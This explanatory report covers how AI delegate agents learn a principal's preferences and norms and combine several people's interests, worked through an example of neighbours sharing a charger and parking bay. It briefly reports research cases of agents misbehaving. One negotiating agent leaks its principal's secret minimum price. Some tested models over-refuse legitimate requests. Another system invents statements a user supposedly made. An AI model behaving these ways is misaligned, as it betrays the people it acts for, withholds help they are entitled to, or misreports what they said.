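# How AI agents learn what people want and follow human norms when they cooperate

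## Background: people, their agents and the rules they share

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as sending messages, making bookings or moving money, with little supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, plan and operate other software. People have begun to send such agents out to deal with others for them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list products that argue with customer-service departments over a bill, ring small businesses to ask about prices, and book restaurant tables. (Li works for Pine AI, the company behind the bill-disputing service.)

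An agent in this position must learn what its own person wants in enough detail to make trade-offs that the person never spelled out. It must also learn the norms of the group it acts in, because its deals affect people it does not represent. These include the other side and sometimes a third party, meaning someone who is affected by the agreement but has no agent in the negotiation. Both problems fall within cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

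### What changes when each agent has its own principal

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A landlord who asks a letting agency to find a tenant is a principal, and so is a firm whose purchasing software orders its paper. A delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or decides for a principal without asking about each step. For example, a program is a delegate if it has permission to sell a bicycle for anything above £150 and closes the sale while the owner sleeps. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a delegate with an advisor, which proposes moves for the person to accept or reject, and a coach, which comments on moves that the person has drafted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as work.

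When all the agents in a system work for one principal, they can settle a disagreement by asking that principal. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose a protocol for agents that answer to different people, and describe the problems that arise when agents have different principals. Nobody has the authority to settle a dispute alone, so the principals must agree among themselves or have an arbiter ready. The agents cannot assume good faith, since another principal's agent may follow different safety rules or have a reason to misreport. Each principal also needs a record that she can check herself afterwards. Their main example is two engineers whose coding agents edit the same login files at the same moment, one to fix a security bug and the other to tidy up duplicated code. Both agents are doing their jobs, but work may still be lost, or the merged file may look plausible and contradict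 itself. Residents of one home whose heating agents have different target temperatures face much the same problem.

Developers train chatbots to help whoever is talking to them, but an agent negotiating for someone talks mostly to the other side. Li and Shi give the example of a woman who is asking $15,000 for her car, will accept no less than $12,000, and tells her agent to keep that minimum secret. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent says that this works and adds that the seller seems pretty motivated. Agents can also fail by being too cautious. When Li and Shi tested 13 models in such episodes against a simulated counterparty, nine did harm in fewer than a fifth of cases, while three did so in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. Other language models did most of the scoring, so the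 gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Preferences, regularities and norms

A preference is a principal's ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Mina prefers an aisle seat to a window seat. Researchers usually write preferences as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Mina might give the aisle 10, the window 7 and the middle seat 1. Doubling all three numbers or adding five to each would leave the preferences they describe unchanged, so nobody can tell from two people's utility numbers alone which of them cares more.

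A value is a general consideration, such as fairness or safety, that people use to justify preferences and norms. A parent who pays extra for a sturdier child seat will cite safety. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, partly because some values may have no common scale. It proposes that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social role and that the people concerned have negotiated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the point to training data. People who pick the better of two model answers are judging whether an answer meets a standard for its kind, rather than reporting what the eventual user wants. The objection is weaker for a delegate with a narrow errand, since whoever books Mina's train does need to know that she prefers an aisle seat. But it still gives a reason to doubt that the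 delegate should respect only her preferences.

A norm is a shared standard of what members of a group must, may or must not do, and a violation usually meets with some response. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, set aside the word's other dictionary sense, an average or typical pattern. That typical pattern is a regularity. In the laundry room of a block of flats, for example, most residents wash on Sundays, which is a regularity. Residents must take their clothes out when the machine stops, which is a norm. Mina would like to wash at midnight, which is a preference. Nobody minds if she washes on a Tuesday, but if she leaves wet clothes in the drum she will find a note on the door. The note is a sanction, a cost or expression of disapproval that falls on someone who breaks a norm. If half the residents left their washing in the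 machine for a month and the notes kept coming, the norm would still hold even though the regularity had changed. An agent that learned only by counting what residents do would wrongly conclude that leaving washing in the machine was allowed.

Norms and preferences are nonetheless connected. According to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they have certain expectations about what others do (empirical expectations) and what others think one ought to do (normative expectations). Since each person's compliance reinforces everyone else's expectations, a norm can sustain itself even if it isn't a good one. The entry on *Social Norms* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

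People can also break norms, which is why Boella and colleagues call them soft constraints. A van with a speed limiter cannot exceed its set speed, but a driver without one can break the speed limit and may be fined. A designer who wants to govern agents with norms therefore has to specify what happens after a violation, which a hard limit never requires.

### Control and cooperation in the delegation game

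An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. If two diners each get the dish the other would have preferred, the outcome is inefficient because swapping would make both better off. An efficient outcome need not be fair, since one diner eating both plates may also be efficient. A social dilemma is a situation where each party gains by defecting, but all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Two households that share a rainwater tank in a dry summer face a social dilemma if each does better by watering freely, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back than if both watered freely.

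Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, combine these ideas in a model with one agent for each principal, where only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' choices gives one set of payoffs to the agents and another to the principals. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' payoffs reflect speed and comfort, with a penalty for congestion, and the passengers have their own preferences.

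| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoffs to cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs to passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| autobahn | autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| autobahn | beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beachfront | autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither car can gain by changing only its own choice. The passengers get 2 and 3, although they could have had 4 and 6.

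If an engineer repairs control completely by giving each car its passenger's payoffs, the good outcome, with car 1 on the beachfront and car 2 on the autobahn, becomes an equilibrium. But the reverse arrangement, where each passenger gets 3, is also an equilibrium. Neither car can help its passenger by switching alone, though both passengers would be better off if both cars switched. If the engineer repairs cooperation instead, the cars keep their own payoffs and work together for the highest total, which is 8. Both arrangements give the cars that total, so their payoffs don't favour the one worth 10 to the passengers over the one worth 6.

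The damage can be far greater than in this example. In a version of the rainwater tank with made-up payoffs, each household gets 99 if both hold back and 1 if both water freely. If only one waters freely, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Perfectly loyal and competent delegates will both water freely, so their principals get 1 each. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in a game with two players and two actions, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range between the best and worst payoffs, even with perfect control and only one equilibrium.

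They also split each problem into alignment and capabilities, which gives four measures.

- Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's utility function with its principal's after putting both on a common scale. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- Individual capability (IC) is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable utility that the agent misses, given what the others do.
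- Collective alignment (CA) measures how close the agents' preferences are to their combined welfare, and equals 1 when all of them have the same preferences.
- Collective capability (CC), for agents that make no individual mistakes, is the share they recover of the gap between their worst equilibrium and their best possible welfare. The cars average 3 in equilibrium and could average 4, so an average of 3.5 would give a CC of 0.5.

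A designer can fix any three of these and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1. The paper's main theorem bounds the welfare that the principals lose. When the agents' scales match the principals' scales up to one common factor r, the bound is

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)].

Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The agents' best possible welfare is w*, and their welfare in the worst equilibrium is w₀ without mistakes and w_ε with mistakes of size ε. The first term comes from the agents' misalignment with their principals, and the second from poor play, whether individual or collective. Because the terms are added, reducing one to zero does not change the other.

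Perfect IA, IC and CC guarantee the principals a Pareto-efficient outcome, but it may fall short of their highest total welfare, because the agents' utilities can give one principal more weight than another. This matters for any scheme that adds up people's utilities. In simulations on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each measure when the other three were held at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The model doesn't include principals who intervene partway through, as real ones do.

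Language models provide some evidence that competent agents with the same aim can clash. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters designed the training to produce the clash, and newer agents could often avoid it by exchanging messages, though they would have little time to do so with an ambulance approaching. Messages may not be enough where the principals' interests diverge. Hammond and colleagues argue that in such cases aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict, which they define as any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among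 parties whose interests partly overlap.

### Ana and Ben

The running example in this report is about two neighbours, Ana and Ben, who share a car charger and a parking bay. They have to decide who gets each one on which nights, and each neighbour has a delegate to negotiate the split. If the delegates don't reach a deal, neither neighbour can use the charger or the bay.

| | All nights on the charger | All nights in the bay | No deal |
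|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Each neighbour has 100 points to divide between the two items, and a share of an item's nights is worth the same share of that item's points. The equal totals are a convention and do not show that Ana and Ben care equally about the outcome. The delegates do not know the numbers in the table at the start, and Ana herself has never put a figure on her parking.

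### Where the field came from

Automated negotiation, one of the older strands, took its standards from economics. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that John Nash characterised the bargain two rational parties should reach in 1950, and that Ariel Rubinstein derived essentially the same bargain from a model of alternating offers in 1982. Computer scientists later built negotiating programs and set up a competition between them. Research on normative multi-agent systems, the subject of a 2005 symposium organised by Boella and colleagues, drew on sociology, law and logic to study programs that can decide whether to follow a norm and can help change it. Assistance games belong to work on aligning machines with people. In these games, a person and an agent share the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues called that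 kind of problem "vertical" coordination and centred cooperative AI on "horizontal" coordination among several principals. They thought machine learning had neglected horizontal coordination. By their rough count, 10 to 15 per cent of the field's citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They wrote that machine agents will often act for particular people and affect others, so researchers need to work out how machines can understand human preferences and how to build human norms and ethics into cooperative arrangements.

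## How an agent learns what one person wants

Ana's delegate cannot bargain well over the charger until it can estimate what a charger night is worth to her. She could write it instructions, but few people could list in advance every trade-off that a negotiation might raise. The delegate can learn the rest through preference elicitation, which is asking her questions or offering her choices to find out what she wants. Machine learning researchers usually call utility "reward", so estimating the utility function that best explains her choices or behaviour is called reward inference. Researchers have four main methods for learning what a person wants, and each fails in a different way.

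### Pairwise choices

The simplest evidence is a choice between two options. The learner's input is a list of pairs with the person's pick from each, and it usually interprets them with the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives every option a utility u and sets the chance that the person picks x over y at

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)/T) / [exp(u(x)/T) + exp(u(y)/T)].

The probability that the person picks x over y is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), of the scaled difference in utility z = (u(x) − u(y))/T. The temperature T measures the noise in her choices. When T is very small, she almost always takes the better option, and when it is very large, she picks either option with nearly equal probability. The learner searches for the utilities that make the recorded picks most probable. If the resulting utility function describes options by features such as price or distance, it can also score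 options that nobody asked about.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, uses such comparisons on a large scale. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that this reduces many people's desires to a single function. Ana's delegate needs to learn only what Ana wants, and she won't sit through thousands of comparisons.

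With so few answers, it makes sense to start from prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Suppose the delegate holds two equally likely hypotheses about Ana. Under the first, the charger is worth 80 points to her and the bay 20. Under the second, the charger is worth 30 and the bay 70. The delegate asks which of the two she would rather have, and sets T at 20 points, which amounts to multiplying the point difference by 0.05. The chance that she says "charger" is then the logistic function of 3, or 0.953, under the first hypothesis, and the logistic function of −2, or 0.119, under the second. She says "charger", and the delegate computes

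P(80/20 given "charger") = (0.5 × 0.953) / (0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.119) ≈ 0.89.

If she had said "bay", the probability of the first hypothesis would have dropped to 0.05.

The result depends heavily on what the delegate assumed beforehand. Utilities and temperature enter the formula only as a ratio, so an Ana with values of 65/35 and a temperature of 10 would also say "charger" with probability 0.953. The delegate therefore can't tell from this answer whether she is steady with a mild preference or erratic with a strong one. Questions about uneven bundles can separate the two cases. If offered one charger night or three bay nights, the 80/20 Ana would tend to take the charger, while the 65/35 Ana would tend to take the bay.

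A worse problem arises if the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses. Suppose Ana values the two items equally and, over twenty questions, says "charger" ten times and "bay" ten times. The delegate would favour 30/70 by odds of more than 4,000 to 1, simply because that hypothesis fits her answers less badly than the other. The obvious fix is to keep many more hypotheses. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a system that interviews people about their investment preferences, uses 200 by default. It also keeps a separate store of rules, because no set of weights can express an absolute condition such as "never on a Sunday".

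### Behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what Ana wants from what she does, so she doesn't have to answer questions. It takes a record of her behaviour and a model of the situation, which specifies the actions open to her and what each would lead to. From these it finds a reward function that would make her behaviour the best, or nearly the best, thing to do. In one common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts by guessing how much weight she puts on different features. It calculates how often a person with those weights, whose choices are slightly random, would take each action in each situation. It then compares the result with the real record, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats until the two match. Ana's delegate could run this on a year of logs from the charger and the bay.

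Many reward functions fit the same record, so the program needs another criterion to choose among them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of someone who always takes option a when b and c are also open, which reveals nothing about how she ranks b against c. This is a serious gap for a negotiator, which will often have to settle for a second choice. If Ana has always parked in the bay, the delegate can't tell from her log whether her second choice would be the street or a paid garage.

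### Assistance games and the value of a question

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward and then act on it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee should bring her coffee instead of seeking coffee for itself. The second is that the method treats the person as an expert who acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

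Their alternative is the assistance game. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which determines the reward that both players receive. The inputs are the possible states and actions and a prior belief about θ that both players know. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. This makes a solution much easier to compute than in the general case, although it can still be very hard.

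Their main example shows why the human would teach the robot. She first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

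The robot gains from asking for a similar reason. Asking raises its expected payoff when the answer could lead it to a better action, so nobody has to program curiosity into it. Suppose that Ben's delegate will concede either all the charger nights or all the bay nights, but not both. Before asking anything, Ana's delegate expects the charger to be worth 55 points to her and the bay 45, so it would take the charger. If it asks first and then follows the evidence, it expects 71.2 points, so the question is worth 16.2 points. The next table continues the calculation for the case where Ana keeps answering "charger". It also gives the expected information in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from a fair coin toss.

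| Question | Belief in 80/20 before asking | Expected information (bits) | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 16.2 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |

After Ana answers "charger" once, only an answer of "bay" would change the delegate's choice, and the delegate thinks that answer is just 14 per cent likely. After she answers "charger" twice, no single answer could change the choice, so another question would not improve this decision, though the delegate would still learn a little. If each question irritates Ana by the equivalent of two points, the delegate should ask only once. These figures treat each answer as independent evidence, but Ana would probably repeat herself if she heard the same question twice, so the delegate would need to vary the wording or the bundles.

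Assistance games are weakest as a description of real users. The best pair of policies assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on how to act and interpret each other, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states explicitly that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. If Ana says "charger" only to give her delegate a strong opening position, a delegate that takes the answer at face value will misunderstand what she wants. In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people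 teach this way.

### Interviews by a language model

These methods usually require somebody to list in advance the features that might matter, but a language model can discover them by talking to the person. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, now an old model, a description of a task and the conversation so far, and had it write the next question. Some interviews used yes-or-no questions, some used open-ended questions, and some asked the person to judge invented cases. Each interview produced a transcript instead of a utility function, and GPT-4 then read the transcript to predict how the person would judge new cases.

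The 388 participants each had up to five minutes to convey, depending on the task, which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with the participants' own answers. Interviews did better than paragraphs participants wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when speed also counted. The sample was too small to confirm several of the differences. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and ease of use may matter as much as accuracy for a delegate that people use every day.

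A language model on its own is unreliable at asking people what they want. Tiwari and colleagues argue that it has no explicit record of what it is still unsure about, and so no principled way to plan a series of questions. It may also focus on an irrelevant remark. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of frontier models in which 29 per cent of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have.

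Several designs from 2026 therefore use a language model to converse with the user and a statistical model to track what the user is likely to want. In the system that Tiwari and colleagues built, each of the 200 hypotheses is a set of weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance. Every answer raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis, much as in Ana's update. The program scores several kinds of question by how much each should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios, and the language model phrases the highest-scoring one. When the user writes freely, the language model rates how relevant the remark is to each dimension, and those ratings update the same hypotheses. In tests with simulated investors, the system's early recommendations were better than those of competing systems, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable.

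Bose and colleagues' program uses correlations between preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can inform several guesses. The program learns these correlations from other users' complete profiles, then asks a new user five questions and predicts their remaining preferences. Its answers matched users' stated preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system that learned by trial and error which questions to ask. The improvement came mainly from the correlations, and choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. The program serves unusual people less well, because its predictions about anything it didn't ask lean towards what similar users want.

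*When to Ask a Question* (2026) helps explain why the correlations between preferences matter so much. It scores an assistant by subtracting one point for each question and one for each wrong guess about a preference. An assistant choosing between two possibilities need not guess wrong more than half the time, so asking about one preference in isolation saves at most half a point on average and loses a whole one. Under this scoring, asking is worthwhile only if the answer also improves guesses about other preferences. Asking about a single preference can be worthwhile when a mistake is worse than a question, as it would be if Ana's delegate were about to sign away her parking for a year.

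Designers also differ over when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (2026) stops once the most informative remaining question is expected to yield less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first. With a cut-off of one tenth, Ana's delegate would ask two questions and skip the third, whose expected information is about 8 per cent of the first one's. Tiwari and colleagues stop when the ranking of options has stayed stable for several turns. That is closer to what a delegate needs, because information that cannot change a decision is useless in the negotiation.

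Much of this evidence comes from simulated users, which is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with invented characters played by GPT-4, which worked for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions. Bose and colleagues found that when their simulated users elaborated on each answer, the trial-and-error system learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator went along with them. A real person would probably have objected. Trading experiments with real participants are a harder test.

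### Goals and errors

Suppose the charger's log shows that Ana plugs in at six every evening, when electricity is most expensive, although the price drops at eleven. The log fits two explanations. She may want a full battery early in case her mother calls, or she may want cheap power and keep forgetting to set the timer. Her delegate should hold out for early slots in the first case and trade them away in the second.

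Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem, which researchers call unidentifiability. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores R and always produces π is enough to prove this. More data cannot help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. If those situations include being asked a question, her answers are also part of the policy, so asking her does not solve the problem by itself.

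Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are that the person wants nothing and just acts that way, that she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and that she wants the reverse and always picks the worst option. Reversing both the goal and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. In Ana's case, values of 20/80 combined with a habit of choosing against her own interests give the same 0.953 chance of "charger" as values of 80/20 and ordinary good sense. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

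They answer that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people pick the better option more often than not, which rules out the perverse Ana. But this assumption is too crude to catch a regular error. If Ana forgets the timer every night, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that she likes paying more. Earlier researchers have tackled this by building particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and estimating them together with the preferences.

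The theorem is less of a problem than it sounds for a delegate with a narrow task, because the delegate can ask Ana about the timer. It must still assume that she is honest and knows what she wants, but that is much safer than assuming that her charging habits are perfect. The difficulty grows with the size of the task. Ana can easily answer a question about a timer, but few people could say with confidence which of their lifelong habits are mistakes.

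### Hidden contexts and changing preferences

Feedback also mixes answers from situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose that Ana values the charger at 80 and the bay at 20 before a long commute, but at 30 and 70 when her sister visits, and that half her answers come from each kind of day. She will choose the charger about 54 per cent of the time. A delegate that cannot see her calendar and fits one utility function to her answers will estimate that the two values differ by about 3 points out of 100, so it will wrongly treat her as nearly indifferent when she has a strong preference on both kinds of day.

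Lambert raises the same concern about chatbot training, where the answer a person picks depends partly on things the reward model has no record of, which can include the visual layout of the options. The natural remedy is to add the missing context to the model. Tiwari and colleagues have their program look for conditional preferences and ask the user to confirm them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose to study weights that vary by context, such as those of a driver who usually wants speed but puts the environment first in crowded districts. Both remedies increase the number of things to learn from the same few answers, and neither works if nobody thinks of the context that matters. When a person's answers split evenly, a delegate can at least ask what differs between the occasions before it concludes that the person is indifferent.

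A harder problem is that preferences may change. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift with experience and can shift while they label a long series of examples, although the usual methods treat each label as independent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which question order changed how people assessed their own values, and others in which an irrelevant number, the last digits of a social security number, changed what people would pay for goods. Ana may have no view on what her parking is worth until somebody asks, and then form one that depends on how they asked. In that case the update partly records the effect of the questioning and does not converge on a number she already had in mind.

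The interviewer may add its own bias. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) used simulations to study how the kinds of information a language model tends to seek shape a series of questions. The simulations left out the wording of questions and answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in real conversations. But they give a reason to check whether two delegates built on different models would learn the same things about Ana.

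Li and colleagues tested whether questioning people changes their answers and found no effect. People who had been interviewed judged the test cases much as people who had written a paragraph about what they wanted did. This suggests that a five-minute chat has little overall effect, but the comparison was between groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. It also could not detect a change that both activities cause, such as forming a view by thinking about the subject. The same experiment showed that people's stated rules can differ from their judgements. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

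A delegate can respond by varying the order of its questions, giving old answers less weight, and asking for judgements on concrete cases as well as for general rules. It can also show Ana the ranking it has inferred, with the answers behind it, and let her correct it before it negotiates. Tiwari and colleagues keep a full log of responses and an editable list of rules partly so that people can oversee the process. These methods aim for a preference that Ana will stand by after seeing what follows from it, which is a reasonable standard for a deal about a charger. They do not recover a "true" preference that existed before the conversation. Critics who think that preferences are the wrong target altogether would want more.

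### Values and their weights

All these methods give the delegate a ranking of outcomes without the reasons behind it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who work on software agents that reach agreements for people, try to learn some of those reasons in two steps. The first, value grounding, estimates what a value such as sustainability means in a particular domain, expressed as a score for how much each option promotes it. The second, value system identification, estimates how much weight each person gives each value.

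In one example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. She gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though the city route is more efficient. If an agent choosing for her knew only the order of her values, it would wrongly pick the city route.

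The first step uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time, and say which is better and by how much. A neural network then learns a score for each value from these comparisons. The experts have to say how much better an option is because the second step adds the scores together, so the differences between scores must be the right size. The second step applies inverse reinforcement learning to one person's behaviour, but now the program has to find only a few weights instead of a whole reward function.

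Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professional caution against saving as many people as possible, and the program recovered every firefighter's weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network. For one driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These estimates still predicted 95 per cent of her preferences between pairs of routes, because fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can explain the same choices.

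This is the identifiability problem again, and here it arises even if the driver is rational. The error does little harm while the roads stay the same. But if she bought an electric car, fuel use and travel time would no longer be correlated in the same way, and a delegate with the fitted weights would start to sacrifice her time for a value she doesn't hold. More observations of the same trips would not reveal the mistake, so the delegate would need to ask her about a case where the two values conflict.

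The tests were also easier than real life. To recover the weights, the program used the simulated agents' complete policies, whereas a real delegate would have only a sample of someone's trips. The agents acted on their values first and used other motives only to break ties, and they combined those values by adding them with no negative weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list most of these limits and say they have not yet run the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

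The two steps also use different evidence. The grounding comes from experts who speak for a whole society, on the assumption that its members roughly agree about what each value means. That assumption may hold for a term such as patient autonomy within one country's hospitals, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that it may fail in a multicultural society. Where it holds, Ana's and Ben's weights apply to the same scores, so anyone combining their preferences can see where their priorities differ, though not which of them cares more.

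## When one agent serves several people

Suppose Ana and Ben replace their two delegates with a single program that assigns the charger and the bay each night. The program can question both neighbours and watch what they do, but it then has to turn two sets of preferences into one schedule. A family's shared assistant has the same job. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes chat formats that have only one user slot, so several people's messages go into it with names attached. A language model serving several people has to trade one person's interests against another's, so it applies some aggregation rule (a method for turning several people's preferences into one decision), even if nobody chose the rule.

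### Sums, products and votes

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this rule. As Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters*, if the principals hold the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, any Pareto-efficient policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. With equal weights, the program gives Ana the charger and Ben the bay, for a total of 80 + 60 = 140.

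The Nash product multiplies people's gains over having no deal. Here it is 80 × 60 = 4,800, the highest available, so the program chooses the same split. Maximising the product favours outcomes that spread the gains more evenly. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same sum, but the first has the higher product. An egalitarian rule goes further and maximises the utility of whoever has least. It would move a sixth of the charger nights from Ana to Ben, leaving each with about 67 points.

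Voting rules need only rankings. If the program considers only whole items, there are four ways to divide the charger and the bay. Under the Borda count with four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. Both neighbours rank getting everything first, and giving Ana the charger and Ben the bay second. That split scores 4, compared with 3 for giving everything to either neighbour and 2 for the reverse split. The scores would be the same if Ana valued the charger at 51 and the bay at 49, because rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels.

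These rules come apart if Ben's numbers triple, to 120 for the charger and 180 for the bay, although his preferences stay the same.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Original numbers | Ben's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | gains and losses in a common unit | Ana charger, Ben bay | Ben has both |
| Nash product | each person's gains over no deal, in any unit | Ana charger, Ben bay | no change |
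| Egalitarian | how well off each person is, on a common scale | Ben has the bay and a sixth of the charger nights | Ana has the charger and half the bay nights |
| Borda count | rankings | Ana charger, Ben bay | no change |

Maximizing the sum now gives Ben both items, because 300 is more than the 260 for the split. The egalitarian rule now favors Ana more, because Ben looks better off than she does. The Nash product triples for every outcome, so its choice stays the same. But that choice depends on what happens without a deal. If Ben could rent a nearby space worth 40 points to him, the Nash product would give him a quarter of the charger nights as well as the bay.

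### Whose scale is right

Ben could insist that the tripled numbers are the accurate ones, and none of his choices could prove him right or wrong, because the tripled numbers rank every outcome as before and lead him to accept the same gambles. Noise in his choices wouldn't settle the question either, since in the Bradley-Terry model tripling the temperature would cancel the change.

A designer could fix a common unit by assuming that everybody has the same temperature, but this would give the most weight to whoever answers most consistently, and Ben may be consistent because he is careful rather than because he cares more. Willingness to pay has a similar fault, since a richer neighbour can bid more for something he wants less. Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to compare two options can indicate how strongly they prefer one. But to compare two people this way, a designer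 has to assume that a second's hesitation means the same for both.

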